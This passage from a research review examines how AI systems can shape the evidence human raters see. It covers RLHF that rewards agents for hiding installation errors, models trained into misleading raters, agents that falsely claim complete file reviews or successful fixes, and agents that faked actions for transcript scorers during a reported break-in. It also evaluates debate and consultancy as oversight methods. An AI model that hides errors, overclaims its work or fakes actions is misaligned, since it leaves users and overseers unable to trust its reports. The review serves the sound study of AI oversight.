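These criteria help a curator choose which questions to answer in the packet, but not which of several realistic answers to give. A developer whose chatbot praises coffee could follow all five and still describe a user with healthy blood pressure. Drawing the user's details at random would prevent this, as would showing the same chatbot response with several different users. The criteria also apply only to questions that somebody thinks to ask. In the lease conversation, for example, nothing would lead a curator to wonder whether the file reader had misreported the document's length.

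## When the AI system determines what the rater can see

When no person chooses what raters see, the AI system itself can shape the evidence about its work, as the chatbot does in the lease case when nobody attaches the log. A coding agent may work for an hour and then hand over a three-paragraph summary. Raters then see only part of what the system did, a condition called partial observability. This matters most when a developer trains on the ratings.

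### When training rewards appearances

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe the problem with a mathematical model:

1. An agent follows a policy π, a rule for choosing its actions, which leads to a true course of events s. Its true return G(s) is the total value the rater would give it if she knew everything.
2. The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log. Different courses of events can produce the same log.
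3. She forms a belief about the rest. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability she gives to the course of events s′ after seeing the log.
4. She values the log at the average return of everything that might lie behind it, weighted by her belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

When the rater compares two logs, her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with her estimates of their returns as the scores. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so with enough comparisons the reward model learns her estimate G_obs instead of the true return G. Training then searches for the policy with the highest average estimate, J_obs(π), rather than the highest average true return, J(π).

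The rater's estimate can be too high or too low. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error E⁺ and the underestimation error E⁻ as:

$$E^{+}(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)) \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

They use the averages of these errors to define two ways in which a trained policy can go wrong compared with the truly best one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the average overestimation error is higher, and so is J_obs. The rater thinks more highly of the agent and overestimates it more.
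- **Overjustification:** the average underestimation error is lower, but so is J. The rater underestimates the agent less, but its work is worse.

On this definition, deceptive inflation doesn't require an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, when spending fifteen minutes on it would have left time to plan the next steps.

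They assume that each course of events always produces the same log. They prove that if training then selects a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, unless the truly best policy would have scored equally well with the rater.

### When hiding an error pays

In one example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater reads a log of the commands' output. A successful installation always prints a message, and a failed one prints an error unless the agent has added an instruction that discards error messages.

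Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts r more. Suppose r is 1 and the CUDA installation succeeds half the time.

If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1. Alternatively, it may have failed to install CUDA and hidden the error, for a return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If the rater gives the second explanation a probability h, she values the log at:

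$$(1-h)\times 1 + h \times (-5) = 1 - 6h$$

When h is 50%, the rater values the silent log at −2 and a log with a visible error at −4, so a failure looks better to her when the agent hides it. The table shows the average returns.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
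| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy logs any error, but training selects the one that hides errors. Hiding errors is deceptive inflation, and the average overestimation error is 1.5 points.

The agent benefits from hiding errors as long as the rater values a silent log above a visible error. The rater values them equally when 1 − 6h = −4, so the threshold is h = 5/6, or about 83%. A rater who thinks a silent log has an 80% chance of concealing a failure will therefore still train the agent to conceal failures. For other penalties, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), which falls to 50% when r is 5.

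If the agent always hides its errors, every silent log conceals a failure, and the correct value of h is 100%. Lang and colleagues show that a perfect Bayesian who knew the agent's policy would make no error on average. Real raters do not know the policy, and the receivers studied by Jin and colleagues often trusted silence too much even in a simple game.

However, greater suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point. If h is 90%, the rater values the resulting silent log at −4.4. She correctly values trying to install CUDA with errors visible at −2.5 on average, so training selects that instead. The result is overjustification, in which the agent shows the rater that it is not hiding anything by attempting an installation that will probably fail.

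### When a needlessly long log pays

In the second example, an agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installation prints output only if it fails. The agent can use a verbose setting that prints a long record, which the rater would rather not read. A successful NumPy installation adds 5 points and a failed one subtracts 1. The verbose record reduces the value of a success by r, which is again 1, and the installation again succeeds half the time.

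If the rater sees no mention of NumPy, the agent may now have either installed it quietly or never tried. If she gives probability t to a quiet installation, she values seeing no mention at 5t. The table leaves out the value of Python, which is the same for every policy.

| What the agent does after installing Python | True return | Rater's estimate, t = 90% | Rater's estimate, t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
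| Stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs NumPy with default logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A trusting rater trains the agent to stop and let her assume that it installed NumPy, while a suspicious rater trains it to print the verbose log. Verbose logging earns the agent more reward when the rater's trust, t, is below 30%, the point where 5t equals 1.5. For a success probability p, the general threshold is (p(6 − r) − 1)/5.

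Training never selects default logging, whatever the value of t, even though it is the best policy. Stopping always looks better to raters because it leaves the same silent log as a quiet success, without the risk of a visible error. So asking raters to be more trusting or more suspicious would not solve the problem.

Lang and colleagues also ran the training in simulation. The switch between policies came where they had predicted in the CUDA example and in all but four cases of the NumPy example. Their simulated rater calculates averages perfectly and is wrong only about facts, so these results show how the problem can arise but not how often it does.

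### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on real people. They trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. Neither model was told to mislead anyone, unlike an adviser assigned to argue for a wrong answer.

For the reading task, 35 experienced readers saw a question, two possible answers, the passage, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, which was far too little time to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases.

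The researchers compared how raters judged outputs from the models before and after RLHF, without telling them which version they were judging. The table gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct, for questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
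| Reading, reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models were trained, raters' approval rates rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The raters were not trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task with both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

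The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, picked misleading extracts from the passage, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model's code was harder to read, and even its wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote. The programming reward simulated the raters' own testing, which a pilot study had found to average 2.4 simple tests per program.

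Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, examined the code and argue that the set-up was unrealistic. During training, the reading model saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage, too little to answer most of the questions. The reward models saw none of the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena reward model, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

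They then gave the full passage to both the reward model and a newer model that could reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. When they restricted the passage again, accuracy was much lower, but it did not fall during training as it had in the original set-up. The missing text therefore explains much of the low accuracy, but perhaps not why accuracy originally fell during training. They corrected only this version of the reading task and did not repeat the human study.

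Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in training software. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text.

The reading results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF because the model usually could not have known the right answer. They do fit Lang and colleagues' account of what happens when the source of the reward has no access to the facts. The programming results are less vulnerable. The training cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues think it somewhat unlikely that such flaws explain most of the programming effect.

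### How accurate agents' reports are

Lang and colleagues' model leaves out systems that tell the rater in words what they have done. Agents now do this routinely, and researchers can check their reports against the record of their actions.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five tasks that resemble the lease case. Each task required an agent to review a set of files, such as the code of a payments service, and report how it had done so. The files were short enough for every model to take in, and the researchers had planted one to four defects in each set. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it, and a language model compared the agent's account with the record of opened files.

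| What the agent did and reported | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% | 32% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 13% | 77% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 36% | 58% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models were no more candid about incomplete reviews. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents led them to open more files but did not make them more honest about the ones they missed.

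The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of these admissions came from a task whose defects were hard to find. A rater who sees only the final reports may still prefer a false claim of completeness to an honest admission. If so, training on her ratings would penalise the admission.

These rates should not be generalised to all agent work, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading after simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

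Reports from everyday work are more accurate, but far from reliable. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

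Many of the false claims came with genuine evidence. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the health check was for the previous version. A rater who also saw the test results or the health check would have had more reason to believe the false report.

Agents' reports can also be almost perfectly accurate. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents wrote mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Of 2,969 reports on whether the agent had succeeded, 2,959 agreed with an independent check. The other ten falsely claimed success. Reports are probably more accurate when success has an exact definition that a program can test, and document reviews rarely have one.

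Research agents have done much worse. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases that its creators inspected. Users report similar problems outside laboratories. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 10.3% of the user-reported failures it collected as cases in which an agent misrepresented its own actions. Because this is a share of complaints, it doesn't measure how often agents do this.

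Developers acknowledge the problem in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

OpenAI has also blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, which is the mechanism Lang and colleagues described. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading accounts of 94% of their incomplete reviews, so the benefits of this training may not carry over to tasks that are possible but tedious.

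Partial observability may not be the cause in every model. Smyth and colleagues point out that if the training tasks were so easy that a model always did the work it reported, training would never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only on harder tasks, even if the graders had seen everything. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

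### Showing raters more of the record

Adding a little to the packet can sometimes solve the problem. In both installation examples, logging the agent's commands as well as their output would be enough. The rater would see the instruction to discard errors, and could tell a quiet NumPy installation from one that never happened. Including the number of pages opened would expose the chatbot's false claim about the lease.

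Such summaries can overstate how much an agent read. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, 18% of the runs that opened every file read fewer than half of the lines. If a developer trained agents on the number of files opened, they might learn to open every file and read very little.

Giving raters the full record takes more of their time, and they may not be able to use it. Wen and colleagues' raters had the passage but could not read it in three minutes. Investigating a doubtful report is also slow. In the conversations Yang and colleagues studied, dealing with a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded work by the agent. The median time was 5.6 minutes, but a few much longer cases raised the average.

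Another model can read the record for the rater. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the full records and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of those the researchers had identified, and 79% of its flags were correct. With a checklist based on the common types of unfaithful claim, it found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. The checking model also affects what the rater sees, however, and a rater who relies on it will not see the 13% of unfaithful claims that it misses even with the checklist.

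The agent may also be able to alter the record. A log is useful evidence only if the agent cannot write to or edit it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked actions.

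### Allowing for what raters believe

A developer that can't show raters everything could instead correct for what they believe. If the developer knew how likely a rater thought each explanation of a silent log was, it could infer her values from her choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in simulation on four cases where standard training had selected the wrong policy. The correction led to the best policy in three, including both NumPy cases, though the researchers attribute one of the three to luck.

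In the remaining case, the agent still hid its errors. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value she places on these two possibilities. Suppose she thinks they are equally likely and values each at 10 points. She would make the same choices if she valued success at 110 points with an agent that suppresses errors and −90 with one that doesn't. More comparisons of the same kind cannot rule out these values, and an agent trained on these values would always suppress errors.

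The correction also requires developers to know what raters believe, which they rarely do. Beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complicated task. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features they care about. They prove that small mistakes about raters' beliefs cause only small mistakes about their values, provided there is no ambiguity like the one in the CUDA example.

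A cheaper compromise would be to collect a few ratings based on the full record and many based on only part of it. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting raters question the system about what they could not see. For this to work, raters would need a reliable way to find out what the system has actually recorded about events, and researchers have not yet found one.

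## Evidence supplied by opponents or found by the raters

A rater who questions an AI system about its work still learns only what the system reveals. An opponent with access to the same record could show her what the system left out, or she could search for evidence herself. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on questions with a known answer, so they can count how often people answer correctly.

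### Hiding the text from the judge

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They reasoned that debate would reward honesty as long as telling a lie is harder than refuting one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser chooses all the evidence and may be defending the wrong answer.

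Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested both with hard questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. A debate went like this:

1. The judge read a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and said how likely she thought each was. She usually said about 50%, because she knew nothing about the story.
2. Two debaters who had the whole story each defended one answer. They could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew that those words were in the story.
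3. The judge asked questions or commented, then updated her probabilities.
4. She either stopped or paid a small penalty for another round.

In consultancy, a single adviser defended a randomly chosen answer, which was wrong half the time. The adviser had twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge saw as much text per round as in a debate.

The researchers scored judges with this formula:

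$$\text{score} = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

Here p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of extra rounds she asked for. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. If she says 90%, she scores −0.15 when she is right and −3.32 when she is wrong, so she does best on average by reporting what she believes.

The stories averaged 27,700 characters in length. Debaters revealed about 3.5% of the text and consultants 5.8%, so the judge's understanding of the story depended almost entirely on what they selected.

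### What an opponent adds

Judges were right in 84% of debates between humans and 74% of consultancies, where a human consultant advised them. Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. Since about half the consultants were honest, the 74% figure implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest.

Judges saw more quoted text in consultancies than in debates, because consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters did together, and consultancies lasted longer. But in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage. Judges' average score was −1.24 in consultancies and −0.89 in debates. In consultancies, they would have done better on average to say 50% and stop before the consultant had written anything.

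The 10-point difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the experiment was not tightly controlled. The researchers introduced consultancy months after the debates began, and the participants changed over that time. Each percentage in their analysis of mistakes is based on only about 25 cases.

When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, adding an opponent made no clear difference to judges' accuracy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers, and judges in consultancies were right more often when it did so (87%) than when it defended the right answer (74%). It was also a poor debater, since 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans.

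In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, to write 16 versions of each argument. They kept the version that a model standing in for the judge rated most persuasive. Across 953 judgements, human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Without an adviser, people were right 60% of the time.

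| Advisers | Judges right, debate | Judges right, consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Humans (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, selected for persuasiveness (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were, this time with language models as judges. More persuasive advisers made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. The extra persuasiveness helped debaters with the correct answer more than their opponents, but it helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. If this holds for human judges, an opponent becomes more valuable as models get better at arguing. All these advisers are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

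Accuracy in debates also rose, from 88% to between 95% and 98%, when Khan and colleagues combined several judges' answers to the same question and weighted them by confidence. This suggests that panels could be more accurate than individual judges, although the gain depends on members making different mistakes.

### Quotations and arguments

Two earlier experiments, in which judges could look at the story themselves for a limited time, found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers produced one argument for each answer, and the arguments did not make judges more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgement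 and could say they were too unsure to answer.

| What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations chosen for each side | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Quotations and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

None of the differences was significant. When the researchers increased the penalty for mistakes, judges declined to answer more often, and they were wrong about 13% of the time whether or not they saw the arguments.

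Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results were better than those of Parrish and colleagues. Their debaters could never be sure that a round was the last, so a false claim might always draw a reply. Their judges could ask questions and had to rely on the debaters, whereas Parrish and colleagues' judges may have learned more from skimming the story than from reading arguments about it.

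Every judge in the table saw quotations that writers had picked to support both answers, so the table shows only the effect of adding arguments, which did not improve accuracy. Parrish and colleagues had already found that such quotations make judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate when it saw only quotations and least accurate when it saw only arguments. Much of an opponent's value may therefore come from the passages he finds, while his commentary gives a dishonest side room to explain them away. In the lease case, pointing the panel to page 41 is probably most of what a critic can usefully do.

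### Judges who already hold a view

Unlike the judges of the science-fiction stories, people rating AI answers on health or politics often have an opinion to defend. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Each participant answered, spent three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers, and then answered again.

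Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy left it at 60.0%, from 61.4%. The small overall change in consultancy hides large movements in both directions:

| Session | Number of sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultant contradicts a judge who is right | 140 | 100% | 49.3% |
| Consultant contradicts a judge who is wrong | 83 | 0% | 74.7% |
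| Consultant supports a judge who is right | 135 | 100% | 89.6% |
| Consultant supports a judge who is wrong | 90 | 0% | 18.9% |

Half the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when a single consultant argued against it. Rahman and colleagues report that about 60% of judges changed their answer when the consultant contradicted them, compared with 14% when it agreed with them. These figures suggest the opposite of the paper's claim that disagreement often triggers resistance.

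People with mainstream views were the easiest to mislead. Their accuracy fell from 63% to 56% with a consultant and rose from 64% to 71% with a debate. The sceptics improved in both set-ups, and debate's advantage for them was too small to be statistically reliable. Across all participants, judgements after a debate were still wrong three times in ten, and the most confident participants were still overconfident.

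### Comparison with an adviser who is usually right

Consultancy may be too weak a baseline. Researchers assign half the consultants to argue for the wrong answer, so a judge who trusts every consultant will be right half the time. If a chatbot is right 75% of the time, someone who trusts all its answers will be right 75% of the time, so adding an opponent is useful only if it raises that person's accuracy above 75%.

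In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot before deciding, and they knew it was right most of the time but not always. Half of them first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers.

After talking to the chatbot, people who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The arguments had no significant effect on how much participants improved, and neither group beat the chatbot's own accuracy of 75%. When the chatbot was wrong, however, those who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated, but it fits their finding that the two arguments made people defer to the chatbot less.

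An opponent could be worth having even if it doesn't change the average verdict, because it may help raters catch rare false reports. If a chatbot is nearly always honest, panel members who trust every report will judge most cases correctly but miss every false one, and catching those may be the panel's purpose.

Recchia and colleagues add that they knew of no published test with human judges in which a method of this kind had beaten a modern model that simply gives its favoured answer. The debate studies show that an opponent protects people from an adviser who lies half the time, but not how much an opponent helps when the adviser is only occasionally wrong.

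### When opposition fails

An opponent can help only by finding and using the evidence. In 46% of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had neglected something important in the story. In Khan and colleagues' study, the correct side chose its evidence poorly in 67% of the debates that were judged wrongly. A weak opponent may even do harm, since McKenzie and colleagues found that a weak case for one side can increase people's confidence in the other.

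Unequal access to evidence is also a problem in courts. Michael and colleagues cite legal critics who point out that American prosecutors have more money than defence lawyers, better access to the crime scene and the cooperation of police and forensic laboratories. Michael and colleagues suggest that using the same AI model for both sides of a debate would remove differences in skill. Even then, one side could have access to more evidence than the other. If a developer gives its own debater the chatbot's logs and a consumer organisation's debater only the conversation, the consumer organisation's debater will not discover that the chatbot stopped reading after twenty pages, however well it argues.

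Debaters normally have a reason to show evidence that favours their own answer, but some evidence may help neither side. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, a debater's score depended only on the probability that the judge gave to his answer, so neither debater could gain by showing that both answers were wrong or that the question made no sense. Such faults affected 13% of the debates that judges got wrong. On the honesty panel, one side argues for "honest" and the other for "dishonest", so neither has a reason to explain that the log is too incomplete to tell.

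The two sides may also share an interest outside the debate. If both work for the developer, or hope to, each might leave out a fault that affects all the developer's products, even when they are assigned opposite answers.

A judge may be unable to use evidence even after it has been presented. About a quarter of the debates that were judged wrongly in Khan and colleagues' study concerned answers that were hard to demonstrate by quotation. Similarly, a chatbot's habit of exaggerating may be clear across five hundred conversations but invisible in any three. In debates about physics in 2020, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could build an argument from so many parts that the opponent knew it was wrong but couldn't identify the flaw. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in debates about stories, where a single passage is often enough to answer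 the question.

Judges also make mistakes unrelated to the advisers. Michael and colleagues' judges had missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the debates they got wrong. In a quarter of those debates, they had stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other. Requiring at least two rounds would prevent that. Asking judges how sure they are only partly helps, because when they were at least 95% confident, they were right just 88% of the time.

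All of this assumes that the judge can trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that, without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which their answer is correct. For an AI agent, the equivalent of verified quotations is a log that neither side can edit.

### Questioning a system or reading a transcript

Most raters read exchanges that someone else had with a model. The evidence is mixed on whether they would judge better if they could ask their own questions.

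Khan and colleagues compared debates in which the judge could question both sides after each round with debates in which the judge read a finished transcript. Judges were equally accurate in both formats. This surprised the researchers, since questions let a judge pursue whatever she is unsure about. Perhaps the opponent had already raised the points the judge would have raised.

A rater's own questions can matter more when there is no opponent. In a 2024 variation on the Turing test, Rathi and colleagues had people read transcripts of others' conversations and decide whether the questioner was talking to a human or an AI. The readers were less accurate than the questioners. Readers can't follow up on a suspicious reply, and they see only the questions someone else thought of.

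Recchia and colleagues looked at 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the chatbot had given the wrong one beforehand. In 40 of them, the participant drew out a contradiction or worked out the answer by combining several replies. In another 20, the chatbot gave the correct answer this time. The questions exposed inconsistencies, so questioning would be less useful against a system that repeats the same false account every time.

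In the consultancies, judges could ask a dishonest consultant anything they liked, but the lack of a decisive passage was still the most common cause of their mistakes. Khan and colleagues note that when a consultant produces no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. Similarly, a panel member who asks the chatbot "Did you read the whole lease?" may be told "Yes" whether or not it did.

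### Raters who search for themselves

Raters who search for evidence can look beyond what the curator selected, but they then depend on what the search engine shows them. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) had American crowd workers rate how misleading about 370 news articles were, on a scale from 1 to 7. One group only read the article. Another also had to search for evidence and paste in the best link they found. Instead of searching, a third group reviewed up to four of those links, including the most popular ones among liberals, moderates and conservatives.

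Both kinds of research reduced the disagreement between liberals and conservatives. Raters who searched for evidence themselves came closest to professional journalists' judgements. The average rating from sixteen or more of these raters predicted a journalist's rating better than the average from three other journalists did.

This is good evidence that searching can help a panel, with some reservations. Only 28% of the people assigned to the searching task passed the entry stage, compared with about 40% in the other two groups, so the searchers may have been more careful people to begin with. The researchers also measured agreement with journalists, who can be wrong. Finally, raters in every group could say that they did not have enough information, but they chose this option less than 3% of the time, even when they had done no research.

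Individual raters are less reliable than the panel averages suggest. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), crowd workers who checked statements with a search engine agreed poorly with one another. Their judgements separated true statements from false ones only after the researchers merged neighbouring points on the rating scale.

Searching online to check false news articles can also make people more likely to believe them, as Aslett and colleagues reported in 2024. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. When a story is false, the easiest coverage to find is often on other sites that repeat it.

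Both results can be true. Resnick and colleagues measured the correlation between the crowd's ratings and a journalist's across articles, which would not change if searching made everyone slightly more trusting of every article. Aslett and colleagues measured belief in false articles, where such a shift would show up as an error. Averaging over many raters also cancels some of the errors caused by unlucky searches, a benefit that a person searching alone does not get.

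People who have already seen an AI's answer tend to look for evidence that supports it. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, on the same four subjects as before. Participants read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong, even when they earned $15 for each correct answer.

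In the end, the participants were right 73% to 74% of the time. They would have done slightly better by accepting every answer without doing any research. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, but the list did not help. Experts thought that only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to be useful.

Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were also right 73% of the time on average, but their results varied much more. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that searching without the answer is better for an individual.

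Having raters find their own evidence could still be better for a panel. If nine people each have a 73% chance of being right and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will be right 93% of the time. If all nine accept the same AI answer, the majority will be right only as often as the AI is. Real mistakes are never completely unrelated, because hard questions are hard for everyone, so the true benefit would be smaller. However, having raters look for evidence before they see the system's own account has no disadvantage.

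### Evidence that is one click away

Curators often give raters sources as links, which few people open. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier question-answering experiment in which participants clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. The sources still made them less likely to accept wrong answers, perhaps because a source's name alone was enough to reassure or worry them.

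Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. They showed 208 participants a claim, an AI system's verdict on it and the system's stated certainty. The same screen included two documents the system had used, and participants could open their text with one click. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or call for more research. They overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and whatever its stated certainty.

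People may call something useful without having read it carefully. Still, the contrast with the earlier experiment suggests that raters neglect linked sources partly because opening them interrupts the task. In a pilot, participants with unlimited time often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers had to add a time limit and change the question to get participants to consider the AI's verdict.

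Participants relied less on the evidence in the documents when the AI also explained its verdict in ordinary language, although they went back to the documents if the explanation seemed thin or flawed. Those who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents. A fluent explanation could therefore do the most harm when raters are already inclined to believe it.

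## Evaluations in which the developer chooses the material

When a developer runs its own evaluation and supplies all the material, raters often have no search engine, and no opponent arguing the other side, that could show them evidence the developer left out. The developer may also decide which version of the model the raters judge and which of their verdicts to release.

### Six choices that affect the verdict

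Suppose the chatbot's developer, rather than the consumer organisation, runs the honesty panel, and the panel finds the chatbot honest. Each choice of material in the table leaves a different question unanswered.

| What the developer chooses | What the favourable verdict fails to establish |
|---|---|
| The model's version and settings | That the version people use is honest, since it may have a different system prompt or different training |
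| The prompts | How often the chatbot is honest in ordinary use, or whether it is honest on subjects the developer left out |
| The outputs | That a typical answer to those prompts is honest, since the developer can generate several and show one |
| The context and the rules | That the panel would reach the same verdict with the log attached, or with its own definition of honesty |
| The answer options | That the panel considers the chatbot honest enough, if the form asked only whether it was more honest than a rival |
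| The results to publish | That other panels, questions or versions produced similar verdicts |

Taking one of these choices away from the developer may achieve little if the developer keeps another. Suppose an outsider picks forty prompts at random and the chatbot misleads users in 20% of its answers. The developer generates three answers to each prompt and shows the panel the best one. If the answers vary independently, all three mislead for only 0.8% of prompts. The panel then has a 73% chance of seeing no misleading answers, when it would have seen about eight without this selection. The chatbot did produce every answer shown, as in the example of the twenty clean transcripts. The developer might select answers this way innocently, by discarding those that look faulty before it sends the packet.

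### How OpenAI built its collective alignment study

OpenAI's collective alignment study of August 2025 is a useful example because the company documented most of these choices and acknowledged many of their limits. Participants judged replies to prompts and did not read the Model Spec itself. The posts by OpenAI and by Hitzig and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. OpenAI took twelve principles from the February 2025 version of the Spec that people could reasonably see as matters of judgement, such as "Be empathetic", "Express uncertainty" and "Don't respond with erotica or gore". It built artificial prompts around them from realistic situations.
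2. A model proposed different views of the ideal reply to each prompt and wrote replies to match. The August post describes three replies of this kind plus one from GPT-4o, while Hitzig and colleagues write that they chose four of the generated replies at random.
3. Participants ranked the four replies, explained their choices and rated a list of criteria.
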